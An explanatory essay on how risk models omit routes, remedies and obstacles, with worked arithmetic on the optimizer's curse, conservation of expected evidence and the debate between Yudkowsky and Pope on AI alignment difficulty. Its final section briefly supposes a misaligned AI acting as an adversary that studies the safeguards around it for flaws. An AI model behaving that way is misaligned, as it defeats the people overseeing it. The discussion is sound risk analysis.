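# Do surprises make advanced technology safer or more dangerous than risk models predict?

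## What a risk model contains and what it leaves out

A risk model is an explicit list of the causal routes by which an activity could end in disaster, with a probability for each step, combined into one figure. Engineers use the method for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, where they call it probabilistic risk assessment, and forecasters apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence and other technologies with little or no record of catastrophe. No such list is complete. The people who draw it up overlook some dangers, and they also overlook some of the difficulties and protections that would stop the dangers they did think of. People disagree about whether readers of a detailed model of catastrophe should therefore expect the true risk to be higher or lower than the model's figure.

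### Routes, steps and the arithmetic

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say that an analyst building a risk model must answer what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do, and the risk is the whole table. Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as "probability times consequence" because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. If every scenario ends in the same catastrophe, the damage column is constant, and a single probability can summarize the rest of the table.

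Each row is then a *route*, a single causal sequence that ends in catastrophe. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a reactor, where a route might start with a pipe break. The analyst then asks what state the plant would be in, whether the core would fail and release radioactive material, and where the weather would carry it. In practice, a route covers a whole class of similar sequences, because spelling out every variant would make the list unmanageable. For example, "pipe break" includes breaks of every kind and size.

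Inside a route every step has to happen, so the probabilities multiply:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

A third step, C, adds another factor, the probability of C given both A and B, and so on for each later step. The probabilities have to be conditional because one failure can make another more likely. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough to cool the plant, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. But if the usual cause of failure is a flood in the room where both pumps stand, the second nearly always fails when the first does, and the probability that both fail is close to one in a hundred. Paté-Cornell counts neglecting such dependence among the main faults of informal risk assessment.

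A hypothetical technology has five routes to catastrophe. In the first, a thief has a 50% chance of obtaining a dangerous version of it. If he does, the defences have a 40% chance of failing to contain him, and if they fail, the damage has a 20% chance of spreading beyond recovery. The chance of catastrophe by this route is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. The other four routes have different steps but also a 4% chance each, and all five are independent, meaning that if one occurs, the others become no more or less likely.

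Between routes the arithmetic changes, because a single route is enough for catastrophe. The easy way is to work out the chance of escaping them all and subtract it from one:

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of escaping any one route is 96%, so the chance of escaping all five is 0.96⁵, or about 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of catastrophe. Adding the five 4% risks gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which more than one route comes about. The difference hardly matters when the probabilities are tiny. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett for the American space agency NASA, describes the whole family of models as "synthetic" because the analyst constructs a set of scenarios and then sums their contributions.

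The 18.5% figure assumes that the five routes are independent. If one hidden cause drove all five, so that they always occurred together, the total would be only 4%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 20%. Shared causes therefore make disaster more likely when they link two backup pumps and less likely when they link two routes, provided that the probability for each pump and each route stays the same.

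Analysts take a model's inputs from whatever sources they can find. Paté-Cornell lists operating statistics, records of similar equipment (the designers of the first nuclear power stations drew on submarine reactors), tests, theoretical models and expert opinion. A new technology has few statistics and little comparable equipment, so analysts rely heavily on experts, and she warns that some of them "may not even know what they do not know". The *model estimate* is the probability that the risk model yields, taken at face value. For the invented technology, it is 18.5%.

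### Missing routes, remedies and obstacles

The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, drew an objection that applies to every table of risk scenarios. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it, the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the analysis is incomplete, and the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative would also need a risk analysis with the same gap. They propose adding a row labelled "other" for every scenario not already listed, then asking what probability that row deserves.

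The objection and the repair both concern missing ways for things to go wrong, but a risk model can also omit something that would have prevented the harm. An *unmodelled factor* is anything missing from the model that affects the outcome. It may be a route to harm, a remedy for it or an obstacle to it.

Suppose a family lists the ways its house could burn down: a pan of oil on the stove, old wiring, a candle. A glass bowl on the windowsill that focuses sunlight on a curtain is a missing route. A neighbour who smells smoke and runs over with an extinguisher is a missing *remedy*, meaning a solution, adaptation or protective response that prevents or limits harm. A locked gate at the end of the lane that delays the fire engine is a missing *obstacle*, meaning a difficulty that blocks or delays somebody's project, whether safe or dangerous. Other things being equal, adding a route can only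 raise the family's estimate of the fire risk, and adding a remedy can only lower it. Adding the gate could raise or lower the estimate, because the gate would also delay an arsonist.

A risk model can also include a danger but give it the wrong probability. Benjamin and colleagues separate *unknown risks*, routes to an accident that nobody had thought of at the time of the estimate, from *underappreciated risks*, routes that people knew about but gave far too low a probability. They class both fatal Space Shuttle accidents as underappreciated risks. They compare the two categories with two kinds of human error. Wrong or uncalled-for actions, such as picking the wrong control, resemble unknown risks because analysts do not anticipate them and so seldom model them. Skipped steps were for a long time an underappreciated risk. Analysts could model these omissions, but misjudged their probability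 until they learned to correct for working conditions. In one later method, a constant shortage of time multiplies the error rate by five.

The distinction between underappreciated and unknown risks matters because evidence can correct a number that is already in the table. A near miss or a failed test, for example, can show that 1% should have been 5%. An unknown risk has no entry to correct, so the forecaster has to estimate how much risk the table leaves out. The boundary is blurred, though, because each row covers a class of events. A kind of pipe break that nobody imagined still falls under "pipe break", and whether it counts as unknown or underappreciated depends on how finely the analyst divided the rows.

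The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out in draft guidance that analysts also leave some factors they have identified out of risk models because there is no agreed method for handling them.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon press briefing in 2002. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recalls hearing a variant from the former NASA administrator William Graham in the late 1990s. People in American weapons development were already using both terms by 1968. An underappreciated risk fits neither label very well, because the forecaster believes she knows the figure but is wrong.

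### The model estimate and the overall estimate

A forecaster who is aware of all this need not believe the 18.5%. Her *overall estimate* is the probability she believes after allowing for the model's omissions and errors. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, write P_K for the probability of failure from known causes and P_T for the probability of failure from any cause. What connects them is P_U, the probability of failure from unknown causes, which Everett and Dezfuli assume to be independent of the known ones:

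P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

This is the earlier rule for independent routes, applied to two routes. The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − P_K)(1 − P_U).

The forecaster needs some basis for P_T besides the model itself, and Everett and Dezfuli use experience with similar systems. The lowest failure rate launch rockets have reached is around one in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli think a new design is unlikely to do better than, say, one in 500. Past rockets are their *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate for it.

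In that equation the overall estimate can never fall below the model estimate, because unknown causes enter only as additional ways to fail. If an expert's P_T is lower than P_K, Everett and Dezfuli take this as a sign of conflicting assumptions, though in a footnote to a later step they allow that P_K might be too high. This may be a fair simplification for a rocket, since its engineers designed most of the protections and know what they are. A model *overstates* risk when its estimate is too high and *understates* it when its estimate is too low. As a general account of what models omit, the equation allows only for understatement, because it has no term for a remedy or an obstacle to disaster that the analyst overlooked.

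### How wide, and which way

An estimate can be very uncertain without being biased in either direction, though people often confuse the two. Paté-Cornell uses a die to explain two sorts of uncertainty. With a fair die, the odds are known and only the next throw is in doubt, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be unbalanced, the odds themselves are in doubt, and the uncertainty is epistemic. A player who suspects that the die is loaded but has no idea which face it favours should still give a six one chance in six. She is more uncertain than she would be with a fair die, but her estimate is the same. If she then learns that the die's owner wins money on sixes, she has a reason to raise it.

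The same is true of the invented technology. A forecaster may think that the 18.5% estimate could be ten percentage points too high or too low, with either error equally likely. Her range is wide, from 8.5% to 28.5%, but her overall estimate is still 18.5%. Great uncertainty in the model therefore doesn't justify a higher or lower figure unless there is a reason to expect the error to be in one direction.

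Published error bands don't help much here. The final NRC guidance divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. These are roughly doubts about the input numbers, whether the model's structure fits reality, and what the model leaves out. Everett and Dezfuli complain that the bands decision-makers usually see reflect only doubt about the inputs. A narrow band can therefore surround a figure that is badly wrong, and its width doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

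### Whose difficulty?

Unmodelled difficulties can make a risk model understate or overstate the danger, depending on whom they hamper. People often cite such difficulties as a reason to expect the error on a particular side, but two people who agree that reality is harder than the model can still disagree about which side. In the theft route, the thief had a 50% chance of obtaining the technology, and the defences had a 40% chance of failing to contain him. If an unforeseen difficulty hampers the engineers who build the defences, the 40% is too low and the model understates the risk. If it hampers the thief, perhaps because he cannot buy a part he needs, the 50% is too high and the model overstates the risk.

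Unforeseen difficulties can spoil safety work, but they can also prevent a catastrophe. Some routes to catastrophe require no skill or effort, as when a pipe corrodes. Others require a person or a process to succeed at something hard, and unforeseen trouble can make that attempt fail. Some difficulties hinder both the safety work and the route to catastrophe, and the net effect then depends on which loses more by the delay. Before a forecaster adjusts her risk estimate for difficulties, she has to identify whose project they would spoil and which steps of which routes depend on it.

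Unmodelled factors often come to light as *surprises*, outcomes or discoveries that had a low probability under the earlier estimate. The model of the invented technology gives a risk of 18.5%. It omits obstacles to keeping the technology safe, obstacles to its becoming dangerous, remedies, and further routes. Do these omissions together make the model overstate or understate the risk, and can a forecaster tell which before the surprises arrive?

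## Whether surprises can have a predictable direction

There is a simple argument that a forecaster cannot know in advance which way surprises will move her estimate. Suppose she puts the risk from a technology at 20% and is about to read a safety report. If she thinks the report is equally likely to move her estimate to 10% or 30%, then 20% is reasonable because it is the average of the two. If she thinks 25% and 35% are the equally likely results, she should already estimate 30%. She should include any change she can foresee in her current estimate, and then expect the remaining surprises to average out to zero.

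The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule behind this argument in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H can be true along with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the forecaster's current belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs she might hold after looking, weighted by their probabilities. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule's textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

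Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took an improper life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a proper life as proof, since they believed witches took care to seem virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison as proof too. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she treats every accident as a sign that a technology is dangerous and every quiet year as a sign that the danger is well hidden.

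### Many small changes and a few large ones

The rule fixes the average change, but the direction of the most likely change can still be obvious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a man about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. The man is 99% sure that his confidence will rise by one percentage point, but he sees a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change he expects is zero.

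Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) also gives an example involving danger, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. After one mile she will pass a sign if the river is safe. She is 80% confident that she will see no sign and that her estimate of the risk will rise to 10%, though she also thinks she will probably live. Her reasoning is consistent because the 20% chance that her risk drops to zero balances the likely increase.

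Bad surprises can therefore be more common than good ones even if no one underestimated the risk, provided that the good ones are larger. Someone who finds that most surprises were bad has learned little about whether the original estimate was too high or too low unless she also knows how large they were.

The rule limits how likely a forecaster can expect a large change in her estimate to be. If she is at 5% today, she can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 10%, because a larger chance would put her average future estimate above 5%. In general, the chance that a probability will reach x times its current value is at most 1 in x. Carlsmith applied the rule to himself. In a 2021 report he had put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of system by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of about 8% if such systems arrived,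 and he realized that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he saw one. He soon more than doubled his estimate. Looking back, he was unsure whether he had received strong enough evidence to justify the change or had been wrong at the start. The rule describes a coherent forecaster, and real people's estimates can stay predictably too high or too low for years if they have never worked out what they expect to believe later.

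### Why the model estimate is exempt

Conservation of expected evidence applies to everything a person believes, taken together, but a model estimate reflects only the probabilities in a table, not the corrections that someone expects to make to the table later.

Suppose an outside team is about to review the model that gave the estimate of 18.5% for the invented technology. The forecaster thinks the team is equally likely to find nothing or to find an omission that raises the figure to 30%, and she would accept either result. Her overall estimate today should then be the average of 18.5% and 30%, which is 24.25%. The review will raise or lower her overall estimate by 5.75 points, so she expects no change on average. But the model estimate will either stay the same or rise by 11.5 points, so she expects it to rise by 5.75 points on average.

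It makes no sense for a forecaster to say that her own estimate is too low, because she could simply raise it. A model's estimate may still be too low, but to believe this she needs a reason to think that the model's errors lean in one direction. At least three things can make them do so: choosing among plans, waiting for the slowest part of a project, and hearing mostly from people who look for trouble.

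### Picking the plan that looks best

A company is choosing among three designs for the defences around the invented technology. All three have a 40% chance of failing, but nobody knows this. The engineers estimate each design's chance of failure separately. Their estimates are unbiased, but the errors have a standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical miss) of ten percentage points. The three estimates might be 47%, 41% and 30%. The company picks the design at 30%, which looks best only because the engineers happened to underestimate its risk. If the company's risk model then uses the 30%, the model understates the risk.

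*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It built on Harrison and March's 1984 work on "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a choice delivers and what the person choosing expected. In the paper's simplest case, three alternatives are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two alternatives, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as more alternatives are added, but more and more slowly.

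For the company, 0.85 of a standard deviation is 8.5 percentage points, so the winning design will seem, on average, to have a 31.5% chance of failing when the true chance is 40%. The model then puts the risk of the theft route at 3.15%, although the true risk is 4%. If the company had chosen from ten designs, the model would give about 2.5%. The risk is underestimated even though none of the engineers was careless or hopeful and each estimate was fair on its own.

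Smith and Winkler also proved that this average error can never be negative, whatever the alternatives are really worth. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, comparing the plan that the company chose with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high, or the company would have picked the other one, and its true value is no higher, because the other plan is the best. The overestimate for the chosen plan is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for the truly best plan. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for the truly best plan averages zero, so the overestimate for the chosen plan averages zero or more.

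It is still reasonable to pick the best-looking plan. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes the mistake to what people believe about the plan afterwards. It describes a decision tree with many branches, each offering a choice between two options. Someone who picks the better-looking option at every branch and then averages the estimates will overvalue the whole tree. A risk model has much the same structure if the engineers chose a separate defence for each route. Each choice adds a small error that makes the system look safer, and these errors do not cancel out as more routes are added.

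A reader of that post was puzzled, because the result seemed to contradict the law of iterated expectations. He worked out that it does not, since the payoffs in the tree are estimates from samples rather than known averages. A coherent forecaster would treat them as such. When she sees a design with an estimated 30% chance of failing, she asks how good such designs usually are, and moves part of the way back towards the usual figure. Smith and Winkler's version of the adjustment is a weighted average:

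adjusted estimate = α × (engineers' estimate) + (1 − α) × (usual figure)

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true values)²)

If real designs differ from one another about as much as the engineers' errors do, α is one half, and with a usual figure of 40%, the 30% becomes 35%. In the company's case the designs do not differ at all, so α is zero and the forecaster returns to 40%, which is correct. This adjustment removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the two spreads and the usual figure. These can come from records for a design with many predecessors, but for a technology with none, the forecaster would be correcting one guess with another.

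The curse also weakens when the alternatives' true values differ, because the chooser then usually picks the best one. Smith and Winkler tested this with three alternatives whose true values were evenly spaced. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out that their published figures were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) showed that the curse weakens much less than they had first reported. With the alternatives one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the chooser picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the chooser picks it 98% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

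The bias from choosing the design with the lowest risk estimate is also weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two designs are equally safe, and each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the company will choose a design whose estimate is too low three times out of four. If both errors come from the same doubtful assumption, both estimates are too low half the time and too high the other half, so choosing between them adds no bias. A bad shared assumption may still make the risk model badly wrong, but it is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low.

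People seem to be subject to the curse in practice. A paper by Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova, described in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), states that people are more likely to overestimate the option they choose when they are more uncertain about what their options are worth. This is a problem for new technologies, because estimates about them are the least certain.

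Whether this makes a risk model too reassuring depends on who made the choice. A thief who picks the most promising of ten break-in plans also picks, on average, one that looks better than it is. If an analyst uses the thief's own estimate of his chances, the model overstates the risk.

### Waiting for the slowest part

Errors can also tend in one direction even when nobody has chosen anything. Suppose the defences consist of two tasks done in parallel, each taking ten days on average with a standard deviation of two days. The defences are ready when the slower task is finished. If one task takes eight days and the other takes twelve, the defences take twelve, and the two days saved on the faster task don't make them ready any sooner.

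The expected finish for two tasks side by side is 11.1 days if their times are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The larger of two such draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the same figure used for the optimizer's curse, and 10 + 2 × 0.56 is about 11.1. With ten tasks, the expected finish is 10 + 2 × 1.54, or about 13.1 days. A planner who allows ten days for each task, and therefore ten days for the project, will underestimate the project's expected length even though each task estimate is right on average. More variable task times make the project later on average, even if the average task takes no longer. This is one of several reasons why large projects run late and over budget.

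In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, calls an exposure *concave* if a change in the bad direction does more harm than an equal change in the good direction does good. Someone with a concave exposure loses from variation on average, even when good and bad changes are equally common. Air travel is one of his examples, because trouble can make a flight many hours late but nothing makes it many hours early. A *convex* exposure is the reverse, so someone who has one gains from variation on average.

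The same thing happens to probabilities when an analyst replaces a range with a single best guess. In the earlier example, each of the two backup pumps had a 1% chance of failure, and the chance of both failing was one in ten thousand. Suppose the analyst is unsure of the pumps' make, and thinks it equally likely to be a perfect one that never fails or a poor one that fails 2% of the time. Her best guess for either pump is still 1%. But the chance of losing both is four in ten thousand with the poor make and zero with the perfect one, so the average is two in ten thousand, twice what she would calculate from her best guess.

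Doubt about the routes lowers the estimated risk, whereas doubt about the pumps raises it. The invented technology has five independent routes at 4% each, which gives 18.5%. Suppose the analyst suspects that all five figures are wrong together, and that each route is equally likely to have no chance or an 8% chance. Five routes at 8% give 34.1%, and averaging that with zero gives 17.0%, which is below the model's 18.5%. So when one doubt covers several entries in the table, using best guesses makes the model underestimate the risk where several safeguards must all fail before harm is done, and overestimate it where any one of several routes is enough. Doubt about the pumps changes the estimate by a much larger proportion, so shared doubt causes larger errors in models that rely on layers of similar safeguards.

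The delay in the two-task project depends on both tasks being necessary. If either task is enough, the project is ready when the faster one finishes, so variation shortens the expected time to 10 − 2 × 0.56, or about 8.9 days. That is good for a safety team working on two alternative defences, but bad if several companies are developing a dangerous product and the first to finish releases it. The delay also disappears if the tasks speed up and slow down together, as they might when both are waiting for the same supplier, because then neither has to wait for the other. A planner who has simulated the variation will already expect 11.1 days, so the delay will not surprise her.

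People who expect unknown facts to make hard projects harder often use rockets as an example. A rocket is close to the extreme case because so many of its parts have to work on the same day. But if surprises delay a project, whether the delay adds to the danger still depends on whose project it is.

### Listening to people who look for trouble

The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes the danger from AI seriously but distrusts very high estimates of it. One reason is that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time on arguments that advanced AI will be catastrophic, and no community has put the same effort into arguments that it won't be. People who find the case silly usually work on something else rather than spend years writing a rebuttal. Their objections therefore stay rough, while the people they disagree with have a practised answer to each one.

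Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full time on defending the faith than on attacking it. A fair-minded listener will hear better arguments from the defenders whether or not the faith is true. Sempere's claim covers both the discovery of arguments and their spread, which affect a risk model in different ways.

What goes into the table depends on what people look for. People who search for routes to disaster find them, but have less reason to notice a protection that nobody designed. Suppose the invented technology has one such protection, which halves the chance of disaster by each of the five routes from 4% to 2%. The correct total is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, but the model omits the protection and still gives 18.5%. That is nearly twice the correct figure, even though every route in the table is real.

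Estimates can become biased as they spread. If ten analysts make unbiased estimates of the thief's chance of obtaining the technology, and people pass on only the most alarming one, the optimizer's curse applies with the sign reversed. With a true chance of 50% and errors of ten percentage points, the estimate that circulates will average 65.4%. A single person can filter her own evidence in a similar way. Carlsmith recalls a conversation in 2018 in which someone worried about AI offered to accept experimental results as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. Carlsmith thought this rule was plainly wrong, and it does violate conservation of expected evidence, because if one result of an experiment would raise a person's estimate of the danger, the opposite result has to lower it.

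Sempere's argument is weaker than it looks against a claim that people have checked. The filter determines which arguments a listener hears, but it doesn't change whether they are sound. His colleagues gave a good counterexample. Defenders of evolution built up the same sort of library of answers to creationists, and evolution is true. If a test has shown that a thief can steal the technology, it hardly matters that the tester hoped to show it. The filter matters most for steps that rest on judgement alone, where the listener cannot check the argument and has to go by how convincing it sounds.

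Selection can also favour arguments for safety. A company that wants a licence for a reactor pays people to find reasons why the reactor is safe, so a regulator who heard only from them would get a one-sided view. Even a determined search for dangers doesn't find all of them, so a long list of warnings may still omit the most important one. Sempere did not try to measure how far selection shifts anyone's estimate. He also didn't dismiss the risk, and still put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%.

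Choosing the most reassuring plan lowers a risk estimate, while choosing the most alarming warning raises it, and both can affect the same route. In the earlier example, the thief has a true 50% chance of obtaining the technology and the defences have a true 40% chance of failing. If the analyst takes the most alarming of three estimates for the thief and the company takes the most reassuring of three designs for the defences, with independent errors of ten points throughout, the model's inputs will average 58.5% for the thief and 31.5% for the defences. The route then comes to 0.585 × 0.315 × 0.2, or about 3.7%, so the errors nearly cancel against the true figure of 4%. If the company chose from ten designs and the analyst still chose from three estimates, the route would come to 2.9%. With ten estimates and three designs it would be 4.1%, and with ten of each it would be 3.2%. To correct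 the figure, a forecaster would need to know how many designs the company turned down and how many estimates were never repeated, which the table doesn't show.

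## The argument that unknown facts make a hard project harder

The biases from choosing, waiting and filtering come from how people make estimates. In a 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky argued that hard projects are another source of bias, because most of the facts an engineer doesn't know will make the project harder. He was talking about AI alignment, the task of building AI systems that do what their makers intend.

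The hosts asked Yudkowsky whether a good outcome was possible. He replied that a good outcome would look like him being wrong. He was sure that he was wrong about something, but the error would have to make alignment easier, and he saw little reason to expect that. Quintin Pope (2023) quotes his comparison to building a rocket in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Anyone who builds a rocket for the first time will be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the error made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel" and steer more easily than its builder had feared.

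Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He granted that some of his analysis had to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He called a hopeful mistake a "positive model violation", or a miracle, meaning that something the model did not predict makes the outcome better than it forecast. His example was that other researchers might understand the problem as well as he did but be unable to write it down, though he did not expect this to be true.

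The longest recent version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They compare alignment with building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, fields in which small mistakes have been disastrous. They put most of the weight on the gap between AI systems too weak to kill everyone, which engineers can study and correct, and the first system strong enough to do it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, complain that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. An analogy can still contain a real argument, and this one has four steps:

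1. The project succeeds only if many things are right at the same time.
2. Nothing has selected the unknown facts to be helpful ones.
3. Unknown facts will therefore hurt the project more often than they help it.
4. The builders get one critical try, so they cannot learn from a failure and build again.

The third step is meant to follow from the first two. The fourth raises the possible harm from a bad surprise beyond the loss of one rocket.

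### Many things right at once

*An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* describes what a flight to the moon required besides a theory of how bodies move through space. Engineers needed new fuels, and materials that could survive the heat of burning them and of re-entry. They had to understand those materials well enough to calculate the stress on individual parts, and they needed radio equipment to monitor the rocket. Many of these problems were at least as hard as the theory.

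A combination lock shows why an unknown fact can easily make such a project fail. Suppose the lock has ten dials with ten positions each, and only one combination opens it. If a builder has set all ten dials correctly and an unknown fact then changes the right position of any one of them, the lock won't open. If she had set one dial wrongly, such a change would open the lock only if it affected that dial (one chance in ten) and moved the right position to where she had set it (one chance in nine), which is one chance in 90. If she had set two dials wrongly, no single change could open it.

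A reader commenting on *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless Follow Up Q and A* makes the same point about AI. Finding out that an engineering problem is weirder than expected does not solve it, because almost everything people might do still misses the goal.

Some difficult projects leave more room for error than this lock does. If any eight correct dials were enough to open it, a builder with all ten right could suffer two bad surprises and still succeed. Pope thinks that machine learning has a lot of this slack. Developers can usually double the size of a neural network or its training data, change nothing else, and still train it successfully. They can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance. They can train a network separately on two tasks, add the two sets of changes together, and get a network that is good at both. In contrast, a rocket with fuel tanks twice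 the intended size would explode, and nobody would weld the top half of one rocket to the bottom half of another. Pope concludes that intuitions from rocketry are a poor guide to machine learning.

One commenter in a discussion of Pope's examples replied that the rocket stood for alignment, not for making an AI system capable. A rocket may tolerate some changes to its parts, but it won't reach the moon if someone randomly doubles the thrust in one manoeuvre. This is a good reply because Pope's examples mostly show that a network still performs its task after a disturbance, and give little evidence about whether it would keep the aims its makers wanted. If its abilities tolerated errors but its aims did not, that tolerance would make matters worse, because a mistake would leave the developers with a powerful system with the wrong aims.

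Pope argues that alignment research is a kind of machine learning research, so its difficulty should resemble that of other machine learning research, for which there is much more evidence. The resemblance is plausible, but no one has measured it. The first premise is safest when someone can name the parts of the project that must be exactly right, and people disagree about which parts those are for alignment.

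### Facts that nobody selected

The second premise requires only that unknown facts be neutral, meaning that nothing selects them to help or harm the builder. The strength of steel, for example, does not depend on whether someone is building a rocket. In a project like the lock, neutral changes still do damage because so few positions work.

Computer security is different because attackers look for the facts that will do the most damage. Pope points out that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, once attackers adapt. He thinks a method that succeeds 99% of the time in training AI systems to have good values will not become less effective with use, because no intelligence is studying it for flaws.

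A commenter on Pope's post objected that the point of artificial intelligence is to build an intelligence, so even if the training process is neutral, the system it produces can think about the safeguards around it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that anyone who had built one would need to think like a security engineer, but he wanted researchers to avoid building one.

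The disagreement is therefore about when the unknown facts stop being neutral. If developers are likely to produce a hostile system without knowing it, some of those facts will be weaknesses that the system is looking for, and the comparison with building a rocket is too mild. But assuming this means assuming that alignment will probably fail, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The version that treats the facts as neutral assumes less of its conclusion, and in it the developers are working against nature rather than an enemy.

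### Overlooked solutions

The third step compares what happens with what somebody expected. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this step misdescribes how people judge difficulty. Someone estimating how hard it will be to build a spacecraft has to think of the problems and then of solutions to them. She may realize that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship, but not that somebody could invent a better heat-resistant tile. People often notice a problem and miss its solution, which makes them too pessimistic.

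Byrnes's point was only about the analogy, and he said he was not arguing that the risk from AI is high or low. He is not optimistic about that risk, however. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he agreed with about 90% of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and thought its conclusions were overdetermined, meaning that several separate arguments each lead to them.

Another commenter defended the comparison by reading Yudkowsky more narrowly, as saying that builders rarely solve a technical problem by accident. It would have been strange for Thomas Edison to pick tungsten for the filament of his light bulb without thinking hard about filaments, and in fact the change to tungsten took decades. Similarly, someone has to invent the tile in Byrnes's example.

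Byrnes answered that this reading no longer fits the conversation. The hosts had asked whether the alignment problem was likely to be solved, and people can deliberately solve a problem with a method that the person assessing it had missed. Both points can be true. A builder should not count on her rocket flying better than its design, but a person who has concluded that the project will fail should allow for designs she hasn't thought of.

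These oversights include both problems and solutions. Suppose an assessor examines ten possible problems, each fatal unless someone solves it. She finds solutions to nine and none to the tenth, so she gives the project no chance of success. If there is a 30% chance that the engineers will find a solution she missed, the project has a 30% chance of overcoming the ten known problems. But if there is also a 50% chance of an eleventh problem that she missed and nobody will solve, the project's chance of success falls to 15%. Her estimate of zero was still too low, even though the unnoticed problem was more likely than the unnoticed solution. If she had assumed that the tenth problem would be solved, her estimate would have been 100%, which is far too high.

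### Harder than who expected?

The commenter who brought up Edison also found a gap in the original argument and tried to fill it. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky is right about alignment, the problem is harder than people think, which is usual, and if the optimists are right, it is easier than people think, which is unusual. But "people" means the optimists in the first case and Yudkowsky in the second, and it is not unusual for an outsider to overestimate how hard something will be.

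Suppose a rocket has a true 50% chance of reaching orbit, but its builder expects 90% and a newspaper critic expects 10%. Over many such launches, the builder would find rocketry harder than she expected, and the critic would find it easier. A record of builders' disappointments would give the builder a reason to lower her estimate, but not the critic, who may have already allowed for them.

Pope's central reply is that Yudkowsky is like an outside commentator explaining why a rocket is doomed, not the aerospace engineer explaining why it will work. Finding that the engineer is wrong about some unspecified thing should lower our estimate of the odds of a successful launch, but finding that the commentator is wrong should raise it. Someone who holds many beliefs that point to disaster should, on average, become more hopeful when he finds a mistake among them.

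Yudkowsky may have meant the rocket comparison to apply to optimists' errors and not his own, since he mentioned "those people who don't think alignment's going to be all that hard" just before making it. Pope thinks it more likely that Yudkowsky meant his own errors. If the warning is for optimists, Pope objects only to the choice of rockets. He considers himself an optimist, and says that learning he was wrong about something should make him think alignment is harder.

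Pope is right that a pessimist who discovers an error in his reasoning should become more hopeful, but the change may be small if he has several independent reasons for his view. Suppose he has five, each with a 60% chance of being correct, and any correct one is enough to make the project fail. The project then succeeds only if all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%. If he learns that one of them is definitely wrong, the chance of success more than doubles to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, but he is still 97% sure of failure. This is the best argument for a pessimist who admits an error and hardly changes his mind, but it does not explain why the error should make him more pessimistic.

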